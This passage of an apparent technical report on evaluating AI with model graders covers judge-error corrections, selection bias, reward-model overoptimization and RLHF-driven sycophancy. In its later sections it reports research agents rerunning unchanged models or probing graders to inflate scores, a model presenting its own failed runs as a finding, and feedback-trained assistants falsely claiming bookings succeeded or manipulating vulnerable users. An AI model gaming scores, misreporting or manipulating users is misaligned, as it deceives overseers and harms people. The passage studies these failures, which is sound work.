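Correcting the new score with the old error rates gives (0.65 + 0.70 − 1) / 0.60, or 58%, which increases the false gain from five points to eight. Only the new specificity brings the estimate back to 50%. Each version therefore needs its own check against trusted labels, particularly if the team trained it on the grader's scores.

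Error rates do seem to move in practice. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compared graders with human votes from Chatbot Arena on three pairs of models. One model in each pair was Claude Opus 4, and a vote for it counted as the positive label. These are their estimates for GPT-4o mini as the grader:

| Claude Opus 4's opponent | Sensitivity | Specificity |
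|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.70 | 0.44 |

Each row is based on only 41 to 49 votes, so some of the variation is chance. But the drop in specificity from 0.74 to 0.44 is larger than chance would usually produce, and a team that applied the first row's rates to the third pair would get a badly wrong answer.

If the team knows what makes the grader err, it can sometimes avoid collecting new labels. Lee and colleagues suggest measuring the grader's error rates separately for groups such as short and long answers, correcting each group's score, and averaging the results. Suppose the grader's specificity is 0.8 on short wrong answers and 0.6 on long ones. Its overall specificity would be 0.7 on an old version whose wrong answers are half short and half long, and 0.6 on a new version that writes only long answers. Correcting by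 length would give the right result for both. It would not help if the new version's wrong answers were more persuasive than the old version's at the same length.

### How many labels the correction needs

A corrected score is uncertain because the team estimates three things, the pass rate and both error rates. If the grader has scored *n* answers, and the team has trusted labels for *m*₀ bad answers and *m*₁ good ones, the variance is approximately:

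[pass rate × (1 − pass rate) / *n* + (1 − *t*)² × specificity × (1 − specificity) / *m*₀ + *t*² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) / *m*₁] / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)²

The 95% confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of this. Lee and colleagues also adjust it slightly when there are few labels. Grading more answers shrinks only the first term, and since grading is cheap, the trusted labels usually determine the width. In simulations with 1,000 graded answers and 200 labels, the intervals contained the true score close to 95% of the time. Intervals based on the raw pass rate almost never did, except at a few values of the true score.

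Lee and colleagues say that about 200 labels give an interval narrower than 0.1 for a grader with a sensitivity of 0.9, a specificity of 0.7 and a pass rate of 30%. This is an easy case, because the corrected score is zero and the interval cannot extend below zero. Even so, their formula gives a width of about 0.13 for 100 labels of each kind, and a width below 0.1 takes roughly 180 of each, so the 200 may be a count per kind. With a pass rate of 60%, as in the team's example, 200 labels give a width of about 0.18, and a width of 0.1 takes about 640.

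A better split between good and bad answers can save some labels. Lee and colleagues start with a pilot of about ten labels of each kind and then aim for this ratio:

*m*₀ / *m*₁ ≈ (1 / pass rate − 1) × √[(1 − specificity) / (1 − sensitivity)]

This puts about 160 of 200 labels on bad answers at a pass rate of 30%, and about 107 at a pass rate of 60%, where an even split is nearly as good. Labelling more of the answers that the grader failed would turn up more bad ones, but it would also distort the error rates the team is trying to measure.

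The team could also ignore the grader and use the share of good answers in a random sample of 200. That estimate would have a margin of 6.9 points either way, compared with about 9 for the corrected score, so using the grader makes the estimate less precise in this example. When sensitivity and specificity are equal, both have to exceed about 0.85 before the correction can beat human labels alone, even in the most favourable case. None of the seven graders that Lee and colleagues tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough to beat human labels alone, although stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough when estimating GPT-4's win rate.

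The extra noise can also spoil a ranking. Lee and colleagues ranked six models 100 times, each time using a different random tenth of the human votes as labels, and counted how often the order exactly matched the one from all the votes:

| Grader | Raw scores | Corrected scores |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1, with 40% of the votes as labels | 61% | 75% |

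GPT-4.1's raw scores already ranked the models in nearly the right order, so with few labels the correction mostly added noise. The correction became worthwhile only with four times as many labels.

### Prediction-powered inference

The Rogan–Gladen correction uses the trusted labels only to measure the grader's error rates. If the labelled answers are a random sample of the ones being scored, they are also direct evidence about quality, and it is wasteful to ignore this. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine the two kinds of evidence:

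estimate = grader's pass rate on unlabelled answers − (grader's pass rate on labelled answers − people's pass rate on labelled answers)

The part in brackets, which they call the rectifier, estimates how far the grader's pass rate is above the true one. Suppose the grader passes 60% of 10,000 unlabelled answers. People label another 200 randomly chosen answers and pass 110 of them (55%), while the grader passes 126 (63%). The grader's pass rate is 8 points too high on these, so the corrected estimate is 60 − 8, or 52%.

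The human labels alone would have given 55%. The estimate is lower because the grader passed a larger share of the labelled answers than of the others, which suggests that the labelled sample happened to contain a larger share of good answers than usual. The grader's verdicts on the other 10,000 help correct for this.

This method makes no assumption about how the grader errs, but a grader whose verdicts have little to do with quality can add more noise than it removes. A later version, PPI++, fixes this by giving the grader a weight *λ*:

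estimate = people's pass rate + *λ* × (grader's pass rate on unlabelled answers − grader's pass rate on labelled answers)

Setting *λ* to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 ignores the grader. The best value of *λ* is roughly the covariance between people's verdicts and the grader's, divided by the variance of the grader's verdicts. In the example, this is about 0.62, which gives an estimate of 53%.

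### Choosing between the two corrections

The following figures are for the team's original grader, with sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.7, when half the answers are good. They assume that the team can grade as many answers as it likes for free:

| Method | Margin of error with 200 labels | Labels needed for a margin of 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±6.9 points | 384 |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | ±8.9 points | 640 |
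| Prediction-powered inference | ±6.0 points | 292 |
| Prediction-powered inference with the best weight | ±5.5 points | 240 |

A margin of 2 points, which is closer to what a research loop needs, would take about 1,500 labels with the best method and 2,400 without a grader.

Chen, Lu and colleagues prove that, with large samples and any imperfect grader that is better than chance, prediction-powered inference has a lower variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction. For pass-or-fail labels, the version with the best weight is as precise as any method using the same data can be. On the three Chatbot Arena pairs, its 90% intervals were 0.27 to 0.30 wide, against 0.76 to 0.96 for Rogan–Gladen. An interval 0.76 wide is almost useless because it covers most of the possible win rates.

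Even where the intervals were narrower, the graders seem to have saved no labels, because the 41 to 49 human votes used as labels would alone give 90% intervals about 0.23 to 0.26 wide. For two of the pairs, the sensitivity and specificity of GPT-5.2 or GPT-4o mini added up to only 1.14, where 1 is guessing, so their verdicts carried little information.

According to the conference summary of *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, the prediction-powered approach is "often, though not always, more reliable". One exception is when the labelled answers come from a different source than the answers being scored. Suppose the team reuses labels from an easier set of questions, on which 75% of answers were good. The grader's two kinds of error cancel out on that set, so it passes 75% of the answers and looks unbiased. Prediction-powered inference therefore makes no correction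 and reports the grader's 60% pass rate on the new answers, when only 50% are good. The Rogan–Gladen correction still gives 50%, because sensitivity is measured only on good answers and specificity only on bad ones, so neither depends on the proportion of good answers. Lee and colleagues compared five estimators under this kind of change, and only Rogan–Gladen remained unbiased.

The method still works when the share of good answers changes, but only if the grader's error rates stay fixed. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a change in length, style or type of prompt could alter them. This weakens the case for the method, because a team usually wants to reuse old labels to score a new version, whose answers may well differ in length or style. Checking whether the rates have changed also takes many new labels. Even if the team knew the old specificity exactly, it would need about 170 newly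 labelled wrong answers for an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 0.7 to 0.6. If it has to do that much labelling, it might as well label a random sample of the new version's answers and use prediction-powered inference.

When labels are very scarce, a team can accept a little bias in return for less noise. The Rogan–Gladen correction is unstable with so few labels because it estimates the grader's error rates first and then treats them as known. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* estimates the error rates and the true score together, and keeps each error rate within a range that is plausible given the labels. This lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods that treat all answers alike. Making separate estimates for answers the grader was more confident about and those it was less confident about lowered it by up to about 30% compared with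 the strongest alternative, with the largest gains when there were few labels.

All these methods correct the score towards the trusted labels, so the result is only as good as the labels. The crowdworkers in Hosking's study, for instance, missed most of the factual errors in assertive answers. A correction based on their labels would understate the error rate just as badly, and adding more of these labels would only narrow the interval around the wrong estimate. It would be better to treat the crowdworkers as the imperfect judge and correct their ratings with a smaller number of expert labels.

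### Correcting the difference between two versions

A team that only wants to know whether a new version is better than the old one can directly correct the difference between their scores. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) does this for machine translation systems that have translated the same texts. Suppose a grader scores the new version 8 points higher on a large set of requests. On a labelled sample, the grader puts the new version 7 points ahead and people put it 2 points ahead. The grader exaggerates the difference by 5 points on the sample, so the estimated improvement is 8 − 5 = 3 points.

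For each request, people's scores for the two versions differ by some amount, and so do the grader's. The correction saves a share of labels roughly equal to the square of the correlation between these two differences. If the correlation is 0.63, the team needs about 40% fewer labels. Because the correlation is squared, even a grader that tends to prefer the worse version can save labels if it does so consistently enough.

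This is a harder test for a grader than scoring single answers. A grader may notice that some requests get poor answers from every version but still be poor at telling which of two versions answered a given request better. A high correlation with people's scores for single answers therefore doesn't guarantee a saving. On the six translation datasets that Gao and colleagues used, scoring both systems on the same texts generally gave more precise comparisons than using different texts for each.

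### Why high agreement can scramble a ranking

A grader's agreeing with people 80% or 90% of the time is not enough reason to skip the correction, though many teams skip it for that reason. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) show in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that if a grader agrees with the trusted labels on a share *r* of answers, its errors could still move a system's score by up to 1 − *r* in either direction, because they could all point the same way. With 84% agreement, a system that is right 70% of the time could score 86%, and one that is right 80% of the time could score 64%. Agreement alone guarantees the right order only if the systems differ by more than 2 × (1 − *r*), which is 32 points in this case. For systems 2 points apart, agreement would have to be above 99%.

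This is a worst case, but something like it happens when a judge grades systems that are better than it is. Suppose the judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and we use its answers as the key. System A gets the same 80 right and 5 more. It makes the same mistakes as the judge on the other 15, so the judge marks those correct and A scores 95. System B gets the same 80 right and 15 more. It shares only 5 of the judge's mistakes, so it scores 85. B is the better system, but it scores lower because the judge marks its 15 additional correct answers as wrong.

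Dorner and colleagues found a milder version of this with real models. They ranked the ten models that topped a public leaderboard in July 2024, using Llama 3 70B's answers to MMLU questions as the answer key. Those answers were right 79% of the time, but the resulting order was very different from the true one. A simulated judge that was right only 60% of the time but made its mistakes at random kept the order almost perfectly. The agreement rate doesn't measure whether a judge's mistakes depend on which system it is grading.

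### How much a grader can save

Correcting the scores solves the problem of bias, but Dorner and colleagues show that it can't save many labels. With unlimited free grading and the best weight, the variance of the prediction-powered estimate is:

variance = (1 − *ρ*²) × variance from human labels alone

where *ρ* is the correlation between the grader's verdicts and the trusted labels. Since the variance from human labels alone halves when their number doubles, using the grader is like multiplying the number of labels by 1 / (1 − *ρ*²). For the team's original grader, *ρ*² is 0.375 and the factor is 1.6, so 200 labels do the work of 320. Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method can do better for pass-or-fail verdicts, unless it also uses information about the individual questions. Grading a million more answers would make no difference.

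High agreement doesn't guarantee any saving. If 95% of answers are good and a grader passes 95% at random, it agrees with the labels 90.5% of the time and has no bias on average. But its correlation with the labels is zero, so the factor is 1.

The main result is that *ρ*² cannot exceed 0.5 when the grader's agreement rate is at least 50% but no higher than the share of answers the evaluated model gets right. The grader can then at most double the value of the labels. Suppose a model gets 90 answers out of 100 right and a grader agrees with the labels on 90. Both make 10 mistakes. At best, the grader catches all 10 bad answers and wrongly fails 10 good ones, so only half of the answers it rejects are bad. This gives a *ρ*² of 0.44 and a factor of 1.8. The factor approaches 2 only as both rates approach 100%.

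In the experiments, the factor was usually lower still. On MMLU, it stayed below 2 except when leading models of the time judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. On MT-Bench, when GPT-4 judged, it came close to 2 for some models but never reached it. Using a judge's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no verdicts raised the factor somewhat, but it stayed below 2 when Llama 3.1 405B judged a stronger model. Splitting MMLU into its 57 subjects rarely helped. When Claude judged the slightly weaker GPT-4, the factor exceeded 2 in only six subjects.

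These judges are old, but newer ones may still face the same limit because the models they evaluate have improved too. The limit depends on how the judge compares with the model it is grading, and teams most want help evaluating their newest and best model.

### When judging is easier than doing

The limit does not apply when the grader makes far fewer mistakes in judging than the model makes in answering. If the grader makes a fraction *ε* as many mistakes as the model, the largest possible factor is 2/*ε*. A grader that makes half as many mistakes could make each label worth up to four labels, and one that makes a tenth as many, up to twenty. The actual factor still depends on the correlation.

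Whether judging is easier than answering depends a lot on what the grader has to work with. A grader without a reference answer tends to struggle where the model does, but it only has to make a comparison if it is given a reference answer, a set of code tests or a narrow criterion such as "tells the user to call for help". Dorner and colleagues also mention tasks with plenty of data for training a specialised grader.

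The advantage shrinks as the model improves. The graders with reference answers in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* were wrong about 11% of the time. If a model is wrong 30% of the time, such a grader makes 0.38 times as many mistakes as the model and can multiply the effective number of trusted labels by at most about 5. Once the model is wrong only 10% of the time, the grader makes more mistakes than the model and can at most double the effective number of labels.

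Rare failures are the hardest case. If an assistant is safe 98% of the time, a grader that detects harmful replies with 97% accuracy makes more mistakes than there are harmful replies. Even with this grader, the team would need at least half as many trusted labels as it would without one.

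## Using a judged score to choose between research ideas

Correcting a score removes the judge's average error, but a team that tries twenty ideas and keeps the one with the highest score will usually still pick one whose corrected score is too high. This happens even if the team never trains a model on the score, because choosing the highest-scoring idea is itself a form of optimization.

### The best of twenty variants

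Suppose true quality and judging error vary independently across 20 variants, each with a standard deviation of 1. Each variant's score is the sum of its quality and error, so the scores have a standard deviation of √(1² + 1²), or 1.41. The highest of 20 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner scores about 2.6 above the average variant (1.87 × 1.41). Quality and error vary equally, so each contributes half of this lead on average, and the winner's true quality is about 1.3 above average. About one time in twenty, the winner's true quality is below average.

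More generally, if both are normally distributed:

expected true lead = lead in score × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

Real searches are often less favourable than this example, because variants of one system tend to differ only slightly. If the true win rates of 20 variants have a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, and the team estimates each from 400 comparisons, each estimate has a standard error of 2.5 points. The variant with the highest measured win rate will lead the average variant by about 5 points, of which only 0.7 reflect a true difference.

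Independent noise shrinks the gain, but the search still tends to favor better variants. In the first example, a perfect judge would find a variant 1.9 better than average, compared with 1.3 for the noisy judge. Judging each variant four times would halve the noise and raise the true gain to about 1.7.

A bias that favors only some variants is worse than noise. Suppose the judge has no noise, but two of the 20 variants write longer answers, and the judge adds an undeserved 2 to each of their scores. One of these two will win 78% of the time, and the winner's average true lead will fall from 1.9 to 1.1. Repeating the judgments won't help. If the team builds its next round on the winner, the new variants will probably write long answers too.

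### Measuring how the true score falls

In the formula above, expected quality always rises with the score, so this kind of noise can't make quality fall as the score rises. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements of such a fall in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human preferences was too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the ground truth. It compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these comparisons to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against each small reward model and tracked how the large one scored the results.

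They optimized in two ways. In best-of-*n* selection, the language model writes *n* answers to a request and the small reward model picks one, with no further training. Reinforcement learning trains the language model to produce answers that the small reward model scores highly. Either way, the true score rose and then fell, while the small reward model's score kept climbing.

To measure how far optimization had gone, the researchers used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the distribution of answers has changed:

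KL = average of log(probability of an answer after optimization / its probability before)

The average is over answers from the optimized model, and the distance *d* is the square root of KL. For best-of-*n*, KL is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, so nobody has to estimate it. Measured from the original model's score, the true score then follows these formulas:

best-of-*n*: true score = *d* × (*α* − *β* × *d*)

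reinforcement learning: true score = *d* × (*α* − *β* × log *d*)

Here *α* controls how quickly the true score improves at first, and *β* controls how strongly further optimization works against it. Both depend on the reward model and the method. The second formula probably fails very close to the starting point, where its slope becomes infinite.

For best-of-*n*, the true score peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*). With invented values of *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.25, the curve looks like this:

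| Answers to choose from | Distance *d* | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 1.43 | 0.92 |
| 148 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first 20 answers, and a very large search loses a third of the gain. The researchers chose the best-of-*n* formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, then tested it on up to 60,000, which makes it more convincing than a curve fitted to all the results afterwards.

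Gao and colleagues think the fall happens mainly because optimization produces answers unlike those the reward model learned from. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. Larger reward models had a smaller *β*, so they withstood more optimization. More data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimization, but its true score peaked at almost the same distance.

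Adding a penalty for moving away from the original model worked no better than stopping early, though the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings. They also found that reinforcement learning moves the model much farther from the original than best-of-*n* does for the same improvement, so *d* can't be used to compare the two. A research loop resembles reinforcement learning in that each round starts from the last winner. But the formulas describe a language model's answers, so a team can't use them to calculate how many research ideas it can safely compare.

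The large reward model was also only a stand-in for what people actually want. The experiment measures how the small model's scores diverge from the large model's under optimization, but it doesn't measure any error in the large model itself. The real problem could therefore be worse than these curves suggest.

### The fall is common but not inevitable

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found similar curves for methods that train a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's verdicts in place of ground truth. The reinforcement learning formula still fitted well, but a simple quadratic in *d* fitted about equally well, so the rise and fall is better established than the exact formula. Correcting for length during training didn't prevent the fall and may have made it worse.

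More preference data raises the best achievable true score, but slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 and found that this score grew with the square root of the logarithm of that number, so each tenfold increase in data added slightly less than the one before. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well (an *R*² of 0.990 against 0.992).

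*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) studied language models used as reward models and found that true scores tended to be higher when the grader or the model being trained was larger. However, the paper used the same evaluator to measure true scores and to choose which training checkpoints to report. The reported peak scores may therefore be partly due to luck, like the winner's score in the 20-variant example.

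Researchers disagree about how general this fall in the true score is. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes it as inevitable for a broad class of methods that select among finished answers. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that an imperfect judge needn't cause a fall. If a judge overrates every answer equally, for example, selecting more strongly can only help. Depending on the judge's errors, the true score can also keep rising, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. The outcome depends on whether the features the judge overrates become more common as the search continues.

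The same paper gives an example from a search over prompts, where no model weights changed. One score measured how well a model's stated reasons matched the expected ones. A new prompt raised this score from 23.1% to 80.0% by getting the model to imitate the expected wording, but it did not make the model more precise at its task of finding defects.

### Four conditions for steering a search

A team can let a judged score steer its research loop if four conditions hold:

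1. Judging an output is easier than producing a good one.
2. The measured gain is larger than the judge's known biases and the luck of selection could produce.
3. Fresh trusted labels confirm that the chosen variant is better.
4. A second judge, which played no part in the search, also finds an improvement.

Research ideas can be easier to check than to invent, which would satisfy the first condition. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents develop new training methods. Understanding and verifying these methods took them far less time than proposing the methods themselves would have. They expect this advantage to shrink if agents optimize only for results and the agents' ideas become harder to follow.

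The agents' own reports are a poor substitute for checking their results. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), subtitled "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise", describes a test in which agents tried to discover a training technique as good as one from a recent human paper they had never seen. Their best efforts achieved 15% of the human technique's gain.

For the second condition, the team can calculate the lead it would expect if no variant were better than the others. With 400 comparisons each, the best of 20 identical variants would lead the average by 1.87 × 2.5, or 4.7 points. If the winner also writes longer answers, and in the team's bias tests padding raises the win rate by 3 points, a lead of 7 or 8 points may not reflect any improvement. Grading the winner again on new requests would remove the 4.7 points due to luck but not the 3 points due to bias.

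Trusted labels can detect both. The team only has to label the winner and the version it would replace, so the number of labels needed doesn't grow with the number of ideas tried. If people compare the two without knowing which is which, about 190 comparisons give an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 60%. Detecting a win rate of 55% takes about 780. Each new candidate also needs labels on new requests. If the winner fails and the team tries the runner-up on the same requests, then the third-placed variant, it gradually ends up using those requests to choose a variant as well as to check it.

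A second judge is cheaper than trusted labels, so the team can consult it more often. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, describes an agent that writes a paper, has a grader from its own model family score it, and revises the paper to raise the score. Unless an outside signal interrupts this loop, the agent can raise the score without improving the research. A grader from another developer can provide that signal. If its score stops rising while the first grader's keeps rising, the team should stop and collect trusted labels.

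The second judge can still miss a bias that both judges share, and model graders often share biases. The second judge's scores also have to stay out of the search. Once the team starts dropping ideas because of those scores, the search is optimizing for both judges and the team needs a third.

Teams can also retrain the judge on new human feedback during a search. Gao and colleagues calculated from their formula that splitting reinforcement learning into *k* rounds, with a new reward model for each, would add *β* × *d* × log *k* to the final true score. Going from one round to two would help as much as going from eight to sixteen. They did not test this prediction, which assumes that *α* and *β* stay the same in every round.

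### Did the agents' gains hold?

AI agents can now try hundreds of ideas in a few days, which makes selection effects much larger. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 ten problems to fix in small language models, including deception, sycophancy and made-up claims. For each problem, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, trained a model with each for about 30 minutes, and tried to raise the model's score on three to five safety benchmarks. Model graders scored some of these benchmarks and fixed rules scored others.

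To score a method, the researchers measured the share of the gap to a perfect result that it closed on each benchmark, then took the geometric mean of those shares. A method that closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third therefore scores zero, whereas an ordinary average would give 60%. The researchers also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. The agents' best methods closed 82% of the gap for deception, 26% for sycophancy and 96% for reward hacking, in which a model exploits a stand-in for the user's goal.

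The gains held up fairly well under independent checking. For all ten problems, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents never saw. The researchers then used this benchmark to choose among the leading methods, so it was no longer a clean test of the ones they chose. They tested those with Petri instead, an automated audit designed to provoke bad behaviour over several turns of conversation. The chosen methods beat the untrained models on almost every problem and conversation length, and also worked on larger models.

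These checks are good evidence that the improvements are real, but not that they are as large as the scores suggest. Beating an untrained model is a fairly weak test, and Petri is a second automated judge, so it can't replace trusted labels. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the best of about 150 noisy scores is biased upwards. This bias also affects their finding that agents beat experienced researchers, who contributed about four ideas per problem and couldn't revise them after seeing results. If both groups' ideas had the same normal distribution of scores, the best of 150 would be about 2.6 standard deviations above average, and the best of four only 1.0. Some of that advantage would be real, because a longer search finds better methods, and some would be luck.

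The agents noticed that luck could raise their scores. The researchers found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of these the agent reran an unchanged model in the hope of a higher score. One agent described this as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its problem, and it was one of the reruns. The researchers excluded all 39, but an honest search over many nearly identical methods would reward luck in much the same way.

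In another experiment, an agent trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 using Petri's score as its target. The agent closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. This result is weaker evidence than the earlier audits because Petri was no longer independent of the search.

Wen and colleagues had more mixed results with an earlier set of agents. The task was to train a strong model using only labels from a weaker one. The score ran from 0, for doing no better than the weak model, to 1, for matching a strong model trained on correct labels. Two researchers reached 0.23 in seven days of work on chat preferences, and nine agents reached 0.97 in five days. The best idea also worked on mathematics and coding, but another worked on mathematics and failed on coding. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the top ideas in Anthropic's production training system, it added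 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They suspect the problem was how they extracted the model's preferences.

This score compared the agents' predictions with stored labels and didn't involve a model grader. But the agents could submit as many predictions as they liked, and they exploited this. Some trained models from many random starting points, kept the one that happened to score best, and used it to train the next generation. Others submitted both possible answers to an uncertain question to see which one raised the score. Limiting submissions stopped this only when the limit was about ten across hundreds of hours of work. Even a correct score becomes less trustworthy when a search can use it without limit.

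Searching against several benchmarks may explain why the later agents' gains transferred more reliably. When Chen and colleagues had agents optimize for just one benchmark, the results did not generalize. But the two projects also used different tasks and tests, so comparing them can't establish whether the number of benchmarks caused the difference. Wen and colleagues advise testing ideas on entirely new datasets, because some of the tricks their agents found also worked on harder questions of the same kind.

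### Benchmark rank and real work

Checking finished work against a professional standard can reveal failures that don't show up in a score that is easier to compute. The research group Epoch AI maintains an index that combines models' results on many benchmarks, and it also tests models on tasks from its own work. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models, including the two that topped the index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

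The index and the work tasks can also rank models differently. In October 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on the index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 ranked lower (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that both averaged 65% on Epoch's own tasks. A team choosing between them on the index alone would have preferred GPT-6 Astra. Those averages cover only 11 tasks, so a single task could move a model's average by up to nine points.

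A score of 65% means that a model's work met 65% of the rubric items. According to Hong and colleagues, Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every one of those tasks if a person had submitted it. The models may have met the easier items and missed the ones that decide whether the work is usable. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output length limit too low, so 22% of its runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A grader that read only the write-up could easily have credited it with an interesting result.

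## Training on human approval

When a team chooses among finished variants, the judge's errors affect which one it keeps. When the team trains on the judge's verdicts, those errors also affect what the system learns to write. The best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), turns ratings into training in three steps:

1. People compare pairs of answers to the same request and pick the better one.
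2. A reward model learns to predict their choices. It usually applies the Bradley–Terry model to single answers, so the difference between two scores is the log-odds that people prefer the first.
3. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

The reward model learns from which answers raters choose, without seeing why they chose them. It learns to reward correctness if raters choose an answer because it is right, but if they choose a wrong answer because they missed the error, it learns in the same way to reward whatever made that answer convincing.

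### How a mild bias becomes a habit

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what this does to a model when raters slightly prefer agreement. They analyse an idealised form of training, with unlimited ratings, in which:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(strength × reward)

The strength is how hard training pushes the model towards high rewards. Suppose a user states a false belief and the model agrees with it in 20% of its answers. Raters prefer the agreeing answers to corrections 60% of the time, which is odds of 1.5. If all agreeing answers get one score and all corrections another, training multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5 to the power of the strength:

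| Training strength | Answers that agree with the false belief |
|---|---|
| 0 (before training) | 20% |
| 1 | 27% |
| 5 | 65% |
| 10 | 94% |

Raters who prefer agreement with a false belief only 60% of the time can therefore still produce a model that nearly always agrees. More ratings would not remove this bias. If the same raters had preferred corrections 60% of the time, a strength of 5 would have cut agreement from 20% to 3%. Training also cannot amplify agreement in a model that never agrees with the false belief.

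Real scores vary from one answer to the next, so the average gap does not fully determine which answers training reinforces. Even if agreeing answers score lower on average, strong training can reinforce agreement when a few of them score extremely high.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each question, they had a model write 64 answers agreeing with the user and 64 correcting the user, then scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers then made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others, as the theory predicts. The 30% to 40% figure applies only to prompts that put pressure on the model, not to ordinary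 requests. The model was also instructed to write the agreeing answers, and ones it produced naturally might score differently.

Their remedy subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. In the example, a penalty of 0.41 (the logarithm of 1.5) would hold agreement at 20%. They prove that the penalty changes the trained model as little as possible while preventing any increase in agreement. However, a team needs to know which beliefs are false and have a reliable detector of agreement, and the model may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes during training.

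### Paid raters and users' reactions

Paid raters usually follow written guidelines and judge answers to other people's requests. Users judge answers to their own requests, often with a single click and no guidelines. The case for using those clicks is that they are cheap and come from the people the product is for. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), from Meta, argues that expert annotators' priorities may not match those of everyday users. Its reward model predicts whether an answer will get a "Love" reaction, and training combines that prediction with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. In live tests, the trained model received 28% more Love reactions. This is good evidence that training can increase the number of reactions, but the test counted what the training rewarded, so it can't establish that the answers were more useful.

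Users' reactions may also be more biased towards agreement than paid ratings. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that someone whose request contains a misconception will probably still hold it when rating the answer, whereas a separate rater may not. They have not tested this. Chatbot Arena voters strongly prefer agreement with invalid moral claims, which is consistent with the conjecture, but the arena differs from other datasets in many ways.

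In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, the assistant tried to book a trip and the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Admitting the error tended to get a thumbs-down, so the assistant learned to claim that the booking had gone through, or to talk the user out of the trip. In another setting, users wanted support for harmful habits such as drug use, and the assistant learned to encourage those habits.

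The researchers then made only some users in the therapy-like conversations responsive to this encouragement. Even when only 2% were responsive, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice. An average over all users would hardly have changed. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little change either, and mixing safety data into the training improved test scores more than behaviour.

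The simulation made targeted manipulation easier to learn than it would be in practice. The researchers had a model write gullibility or dependence into the vulnerable users' background descriptions, which provided clues to who was vulnerable, and the simulated ratings followed a consistent pattern. The experiment shows that training can produce targeted manipulation, but it doesn't measure how often real feedback would produce it.

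### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI trained an update to GPT-4o on real users' ratings and rolled it out in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025, when ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI published explanations on 29 April and 2 May.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. OpenAI's later *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a much more specific explanation. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, covering matters such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The GPT‑4o update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial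 on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

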